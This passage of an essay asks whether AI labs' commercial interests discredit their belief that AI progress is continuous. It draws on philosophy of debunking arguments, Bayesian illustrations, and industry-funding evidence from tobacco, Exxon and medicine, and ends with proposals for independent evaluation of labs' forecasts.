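The people who doubt continuity also have interests. MIRI depends on donations, and its warnings would be less urgent if labs could learn from each model how to make the next one safe. Soares and Yudkowsky have staked their reputations on the view that this will not work. Critics say that OpenAI believes what makes its organisation necessary, and a sceptic could say the same of Soares and Yudkowsky.

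Apart from MIRI, groups that benefit from concern about AI mostly do not believe in jumps, though they should if an interest in alarming people produced that belief. AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project also appeal to people who worry about AI, and neither bases its case on a large jump relative to inputs. An organisation can evidently attract support by warning about AI without predicting a jump. Money is therefore a poor explanation for MIRI's position, but reputation remains a possible one. Yudkowsky was already arguing for abrupt progress in 2008, when few people would pay to hear about AI risk. By then he had founded an institute around his ideas, and after so many years of public argument, changing his mind would damage his reputation.

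People who expect less dramatic change can have the same problem. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical that AI will improve itself into a sudden takeoff. The essay's introduction praises Naam for predicting the solar and battery revolutions. A writer known for spotting steady trends in technology has a reason to expect another.

AI Impacts has faced a similar charge. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that its survey questions about human extinction themselves promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. If AI Impacts does lean towards alarm, it had a reason to conclude that technologies often leap ahead without warning. It concluded the opposite, which makes its finding more credible than the same finding from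 a lab.

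## Whether a motive bears on the truth of the assumption

AI labs and their critics both have reasons to want their own view of AI progress to be right, but those reasons don't affect whether progress will be continuous. Judging a claim true or false merely by the origin of the belief is called the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong, and if the position had cost her campaign donations instead, any courage she showed wouldn't make it right. Likewise, the money that labs stand to make if progress is continuous is not evidence that it will be discontinuous. When Amodei calls for a slowdown that could cost Anthropic revenue, the potential loss is at most evidence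 that he is sincere.

The writer C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake "Bulverism" in 1941. A Bulverist assumes, without showing it, that an opponent is wrong, and then explains how the error came about. Lewis attributed the method to an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Lewis also imagined a man who believes, after doing his accounts, that he has a lot of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums, because studying the man's psychology won't show whether they are right. If they are wrong, the friend can then ask whether wishful thinking caused the error.

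A critic who says only that OpenAI believes in continuous progress because it sells AI models is committing what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is explaining why someone holds a belief without first showing that it is false. Most critics in this debate also argue about whether the assumption is true. But Lewis's advice to check a claim before looking for a motive assumes that the critic can see the evidence, and the public can see only some of the labs' evidence.

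### When the origin of a belief matters

Klement thinks logic textbooks go too far when they condemn all reasoning from a belief's origin to whether it is true. Some ways of forming beliefs are reliable, meaning they produce true beliefs much more often than false ones. If someone believes the cat is on the mat because she saw it there in broad daylight, the origin of her belief is a good reason to think it true.

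A belief's origin is much harder to use as evidence that the belief is false. The belief would have to come from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, one that usually gets things wrong, and few processes are that bad. Klement puts wishful thinking in the same class as asking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers. The eight-ball is unreliable but not anti-reliable, because it is right half the time.

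People who believe whatever is convenient are right as often as convenient beliefs are true. If 60% of the convenient things that companies believe about their technology were true, an observer who learned that a company held a belief purely for convenience would still be 60% confident in it. To argue that the belief is probably false, a critic would need to show that convenient beliefs of this kind are usually false.

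Klement is most interested in arguments that infer that a belief is true from the fact that someone holds it. For example, someone who is sure that Athens will host the 2004 Olympics, but has forgotten why, may reason that he must have read it somewhere trustworthy. People make a similar argument about AI. The labs have seen more frontier models than anyone else and all three expect continuity, so presumably they have learned from those models that progress is continuous.

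An argument from the labs' expertise fails if something else better explains their belief. Klement gives the example of a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store. He is probably going to buy something, but that conclusion no longer holds if we add that he is wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol. Adding that each lab would lose a great deal of money by rejecting continuity weakens the argument from expertise in the same way. A critic can therefore bring up money in reply to "trust the people who build the models" without committing a fallacy, but the commercial explanation does not answer an argument based on a graph of the models' scores.

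### Irrelevant causes

A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby is called Owen. Cases are harder when the cause has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

A belief may be justified even if the person who holds it would have believed something else in different circumstances. Someone raised by a tribe of flat-earthers would believe that the Earth is flat, but as *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* points out, this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. So a critic cannot cast doubt on the assumption of continuous progress just by saying that DeepMind's researchers would hold a different view if they had gone to work for MIRI.

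Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, tries to separate harmless causes of belief from worrying ones. Her first example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. According to Vavova, White thinks such cases are worrying only because intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole country, the lack of disagreement would not make its beliefs any sounder. If she is right, the labs' motives would deserve attention even if every expert expected continuous progress.

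Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and find the evidence overwhelming. The experimenters then tell you that they used subliminal cues to prime half the participants to read the data that way, and they won't say which half you were in. Rereading the data won't tell you whether you were primed, since a primed participant would find it convincing too. You should become less confident in your reading, even if you weren't primed. The experimenters need not become less confident in theirs, because they have no particular reason to think that anyone primed them.

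Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that people must drop a belief unless they can independently prove themselves reliable. White had pointed out that such a rule leads to general scepticism, because nobody can prove their reliability without relying on some of their beliefs.

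A lab researcher who suspects they are biased is in a milder version of the pet-therapy experiment. Finding the trend lines persuasive does not help, because a biased researcher would find them persuasive too. Kunda's caffeine experiment gives an independent reason for some doubt, though a less definite one than a 50% chance of having been primed. However, people without a stake, such as those at AI Impacts, reached a similar conclusion. This is the right kind of reassurance because it does not depend on how convincing the evidence looks from inside a lab.

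### The argument about the labs

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of an argument that discredits a belief by its origin. The causal premise states what explains the belief. The epistemic premise states that this explanation is "off track", meaning that it has no connection with whether the belief is true. It follows that the person is not justified in holding the belief. Applied to the labs, the argument runs:

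- *Causal premise.* The labs believe that progress is continuous because the belief is good for business.
- *Epistemic premise.* Whether a belief is good for business has no connection with whether it is true.
- *Conclusion.* The labs are not justified in believing that progress is continuous.

The causal premise requires the suspect cause to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for evidence. Kahane writes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that this does nothing to discredit relativity. A motive that only started someone thinking isn't enough. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might have led Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might then have sustained his views.

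DeepMind's researchers could likewise have had a commercial reason to investigate continuity and still have found good evidence for it. They relied mainly on sources from outside the labs and included points that weaken their own case. The premise that commercial interest explains their belief therefore looks false, although it may have made them somewhat more confident than they should be. That premise is more plausible for OpenAI, which offers little evidence and has not explained why it changed its mind, and most plausible for OpenAI's further claim that public release makes later models safer.

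Commercial incentives may also affect which firms remain frontier labs, which complicates the causal premise. Kahane mentions the philosopher Tim Mulgan's observation about the experience machine, a thought experiment that most philosophers regard as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates find it unconvincing, but few of them become professional philosophers. The professional consensus is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even if every philosopher reasoned honestly. Similarly, a firm that stopped scaling would no longer be a frontier lab. In that case, money would explain why the labs agree but not why any particular researcher holds the view, so it would undermine the agreement as evidence without undermining the researcher's own reasons.

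The epistemic premise is only partly true of the labs. Kahane illustrates off-track belief with a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. A lab about to spend billions of dollars on a training run, by contrast, has a strong commercial reason to forecast accurately from its scaling curves, because it will lose much of that money if it has misjudged what the run will produce.

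Commercial pressure gives labs a reason to be right about the general trend, but much less reason to be right about rare, dangerous large jumps, which the continuity premise rules out. A lab can profit for years from forecasts that are right on average and wrong once. If a model made a sudden leap and did enormous damage, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm, and the company might have no second chance to learn from its mistake.

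Even if both premises held, they would show only that the labs' belief is unjustified, and Kahane stresses that this does not show the belief is false. The same form of argument can also be made against both sides of a dispute. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) examines how often people can rationally keep their own view by attributing bias to those who disagree. If OpenAI dismissed MIRI because its founders have reputations to protect, and MIRI dismissed OpenAI because it has products to sell, neither would have learned anything about AI.

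### How much a lab's word is worth

Politicians, journalists and investors who want to know whether the next model could be a leap usually can't assess a scaling law, so they have to take somebody's word for it. That person's motives then matter a great deal, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose an observer is 60% confident in the continuity premise, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a lab then asserts it. A lab with no commercial stake might assert the premise with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The assertion would then be three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. The observer's odds would triple to 4.5 to 1, which is about 82% confidence.

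Now suppose the lab's interests would lead it to assert the premise with probability 0.85 even if it were false. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and the observer ends up about 61% confident. The motive removes nearly all the support that the lab's assertion would have given the premise. But it does not lower the observer's confidence below 60%, because an assertion the lab would have made anyway is not evidence against the premise.

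A lab with a commercial motive would probably also be more likely to assert the premise if it were true, say with probability 0.99. The table includes this case and shows the result if the lab expresses doubt instead.

| The lab | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Confidence after the lab asserts it | Confidence after the lab doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0.90 | 0.30 | 82% | 18% |
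| Stake affects only false assertions | 0.90 | 0.85 | 61% | 50% |
| Stake affects both | 0.99 | 0.85 | 64% | 9% |

In the last case, the lab's doubts are strong evidence, unlike its assertions, because an interested party rarely volunteers bad news without a reason. Shah and colleagues conceded that smoother ways of scoring may not support their assumption, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects further "capability jumps". Those statements deserve more weight than the same companies' reassurances.

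Agreement among the labs also loses most of its value as evidence. If three labs without a stake each asserted the premise independently, the combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the observer would become 98% confident. With a ratio of 1.06 for each lab, three assertions would raise the observer's confidence to only 64%.

A lab's claim that progress is continuous could count as evidence against continuity only if the lab were more likely to make the claim when it was false. This is possible, since a company that has just discovered a problem has more need to reassure people than one that has not. A critic of the AI labs would have to show that they talk about continuity more when their results look less continuous. The record offers mixed support for this at best. OpenAI announced its belief in continuity a few months after reasoning models had produced an unusually large gain, but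 when its log-perplexity curve bent sharply in 2026, it published the curve and proposed limits on training.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an argument that outsiders can check. Ruan and colleagues fitted their scaling laws to public models, so anyone with enough time can repeat the fit. If the result holds up, it doesn't matter who paid for it. But outsiders can check only part of many of the labs' arguments. Anyone can work out how steeply OpenAI's log-perplexity fell, but only OpenAI has the private code on which it measured the scores, so the argument is only as trustworthy as OpenAI's word for those scores.

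### Results that go unreported

Checking each published result is not enough, because a lab can publish only correct results and still mislead people by withholding unwelcome ones.

Suppose a lab tracks 20 separate measures of its models' abilities. Each measure has a 90% chance of looking smooth if progress is continuous and a 50% chance if it isn't. If an observer sees five measures chosen at random and all are smooth, the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19, which raises the observer's confidence that progress is continuous from 60% to 97%. But if the lab chooses which five to publish, it can almost always find five smooth ones, since the chance that at least five of the 20 look smooth is over 99% even if progress is discontinuous. The observer should then stay at about 60%. Checking the five measures won't help, because there is nothing wrong with them.

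The labs did not decide what researchers published about older technologies and open models, so that public research is largely free of this kind of selection. DeepMind did choose which findings to mention when it summarised the research, and it left out several inconvenient ones. But readers can discover such omissions by reading the original papers, so selective citation does limited damage.

Labs' commercial incentives could partly influence the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch calculates the scores itself, but mostly for models that the labs have decided to release. If a lab trained a strange or alarming model and kept it private, that model would not appear in the public trend.

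A commercial motive could most easily distort evidence from inside the labs, such as scores on private tests, trial runs and staff accounts of surprises. OpenAI chose the code sample, the 13 models and the publication date for its log-perplexity figures. Anthropic chose which unreleased models to score on its own index. In both cases the published curves showed an acceleration, which a lab trying to make progress look steady would have had reason to hide. The labs therefore don't seem to have selected these results to favour continuity, although a company preparing to sell shares might be glad to publish an impressive acceleration. Reports that nothing unexpected happened during training deserve more suspicion, because outsiders can't tell how many training runs went unreported.

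Sponsors can influence research in ways other than suppression. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) mentions several, including how researchers frame the question, design the study and "spin" the conclusions. For AI, framing may matter most. A lab that asks whether average scores rise smoothly will usually get a more comforting answer than one that asks how often a model gains a single dangerous skill without warning, though both answers can be accurate.

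### Tobacco and oil

Critics often support the charge against AI labs by comparing them to older industries. The MIRI response to OpenAI quotes a 1954 advertisement in which tobacco companies told smokers that the statistics on lung cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. It also quotes a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil predicted that science would probably know more about the causes of global warming within a decade. The author thinks OpenAI uses uncertainty similarly, as an excuse to keep going until no uncertainty is left.

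Both companies treat what nobody knows as a reason to carry on, but the comparison fits OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty" better than its belief in continuity. A lab that appeals to continuity claims to know something about how AI will develop, and researchers can test that claim against the next few models. The tobacco advertisement also disputed the harm, whereas OpenAI accepts that AI could cause an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

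The examples also can't show that corporate reassurances are usually false. People remember those two advertisements because the companies turned out to be wrong. To show that such statements are anti-reliable in Klement's sense, a critic would have to collect reassurances from many industries and count how many proved false. The MIRI author has a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives: if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait before building it.

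Exxon offers a more specific lesson. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers, and gathered every projection of global warming made between 1977 and 2003. They compared these with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, Exxon's scientists had expected warming of about 0.2°C per decade, much the same as academic and government scientists did. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain climate models were. (Mobil was a separate company until 1999, so its 1997 advertisement is not itself a case of Exxon contradicting its own scientists.)

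Exxon's commercial interests therefore affected what it told the public but did not ruin its research. An AI lab would be repeating this pattern if it forecast large jumps internally while publicly promising continuous progress. No such forecasts have come to light, but historians and journalists learned what Exxon knew only long afterwards, so the lack of leaks is so far only weak evidence that the labs have no such forecasts.

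The labs already seem to differ from Exxon in one respect, because Pachocki published his expectation of further jumps under his own name while OpenAI was still defending iterative deployment. If Exxon's executives had done the equivalent, there would have been no scandal to uncover. The Exxon case still suggests giving more weight to what a lab's scientists write for other scientists than to what the company writes for the public, especially where the two differ.

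### Medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

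If sponsored and independent studies were otherwise alike, about one in five of the favourable sponsored results (0.27/1.27) would have been unfavourable with independent funding. But they may not be alike, since companies can choose to run trials mainly on drugs they already expect to succeed.

The usual signs of poor research did not explain the difference. Cochrane found no more selective reporting of outcomes in sponsored studies than in others, and sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who is receiving which treatment). But conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). OpenAI did something similar when it treated failures its own tests had missed as support for iterative deployment.

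More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry and other funding. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse in animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, where 9 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had favourable results, compared with 18 of 25 others. With so few studies, this could be chance. We would also expect this result if companies want to know whether a drug works before they spend heavily on human trials, much as a lab wants an accurate forecast before it pays for a training run.

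The medical figures can be put into the earlier calculation, although they measure something slightly different. If a stake made a lab 1.27 times as likely to assert continuity when it was false, the probability of that assertion would rise from 0.3 to 0.38, and the observer would end up 78% confident instead of 82%. A lab's assertion would therefore keep most of its value as evidence if the bias were the size of the one in medicine. The figure of 0.85 corresponds to a much stronger bias.

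The bias in AI could well be larger than in medicine. Drug companies have to satisfy regulators before they can sell anything, and researchers have agreed methods for running a trial. Nobody has agreed how to measure a jump in AI capability, and only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so independent teams can't easily repeat the experiment. On the other hand, an AI lab has less at stake in any single result, because continuity is a claim about a whole technology, whereas a drug trial determines whether a particular product succeeds. Nobody has yet collected studies of how smoothly AI capabilities grow and compared their results by source of funding, as Lundh and colleagues did for medical studies.

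### Who should bear the burden of proof

A motive can affect who has the burden of proof, whether or not it affects a lab's credibility. The MIRI author argues that if a company announces that it is building something far more intelligent than humanity, does not know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, "it's on them to demonstrate that it will not cause everyone to die".

How much proof to demand depends on what happens if the assumption is wrong. Suppose that scaling up brings a benefit of 1 if the assumption of continuity is true and a loss of 19 if it is false. Scaling up is then worthwhile only if the probability that the assumption is true exceeds 19/(19 + 1), or 95%. For a lab that collects the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the loss, or 3.8, the probability need only exceed 3.8/(3.8 + 1), or 79%. If the true probability is 85%, the lab will want to scale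 up even though everyone else should want it to wait.

In this example, the lab and the public are both unbiased and agree about the evidence. They differ only in what they stand to lose. So there is good reason not to let a lab decide how much evidence is enough, even if critics could never show that money had distorted its beliefs. The gap is smaller for a disaster that kills everyone, because the lab's own staff would die too. The public's threshold also falls if waiting would delay large benefits, such as medical ones. If the benefit in the example were 4 instead of 1, the threshold would be 19/23, or 83%, and the public should want the lab to go ahead too.

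Placing the burden of proof on the labs also makes practical sense because they have the evidence. An outsider can't show that an unreleased model is off trend without access to it. But the burden has to be one that a lab could meet. Nobody can prove that large jumps never happen, and requiring such proof would resemble the rule Vavova rejects, that people must prove their own reliability from nothing. It would be more reasonable to expect a lab to show that its forecasts for the last few models were accurate, and that the next model is a small enough step for those forecasts to apply.

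### Who should do the checking

Learning that a belief has a suspect origin may not justify giving it up, but can still be a reason to investigate further. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases", and the labs' belief in continuous progress is a good example. The labs benefit from it enough to warrant a closer look, but the evidence for it is too strong to dismiss for that reason.

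Outside checks would also help the labs by making their claims more credible. In the illustrative calculation, a lab with a commercial motive would assert continuity with probability 0.85 even if the assumption were false. If the risk of exposure brought that probability back down to 0.3, the lab's assertion would again raise an observer's confidence to 82%.

Experience in medicine suggests that reading the labs' reports more carefully would not be enough. The standard checklists missed the bias that Cochrane found. Among the most cited trials with industry funding, 90% of those with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that publishing the protocol made the results less favourable. Only 5 of the 409 trials counted as having shared their data.

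An outside evaluator therefore needs to choose some of the tasks and see all of the results. Before a training run, a lab could give the evaluator its forecast of how the model will score on tasks the evaluator has picked. The evaluator would test the finished model and publish every score, including those the lab predicted badly. The lab could not then drop an unwelcome result or switch to a smoother measure. The evaluators Anthropic has invited could do this if Anthropic could not stop them from publishing. Critics who expect large jumps could submit forecasts for the same training runs.
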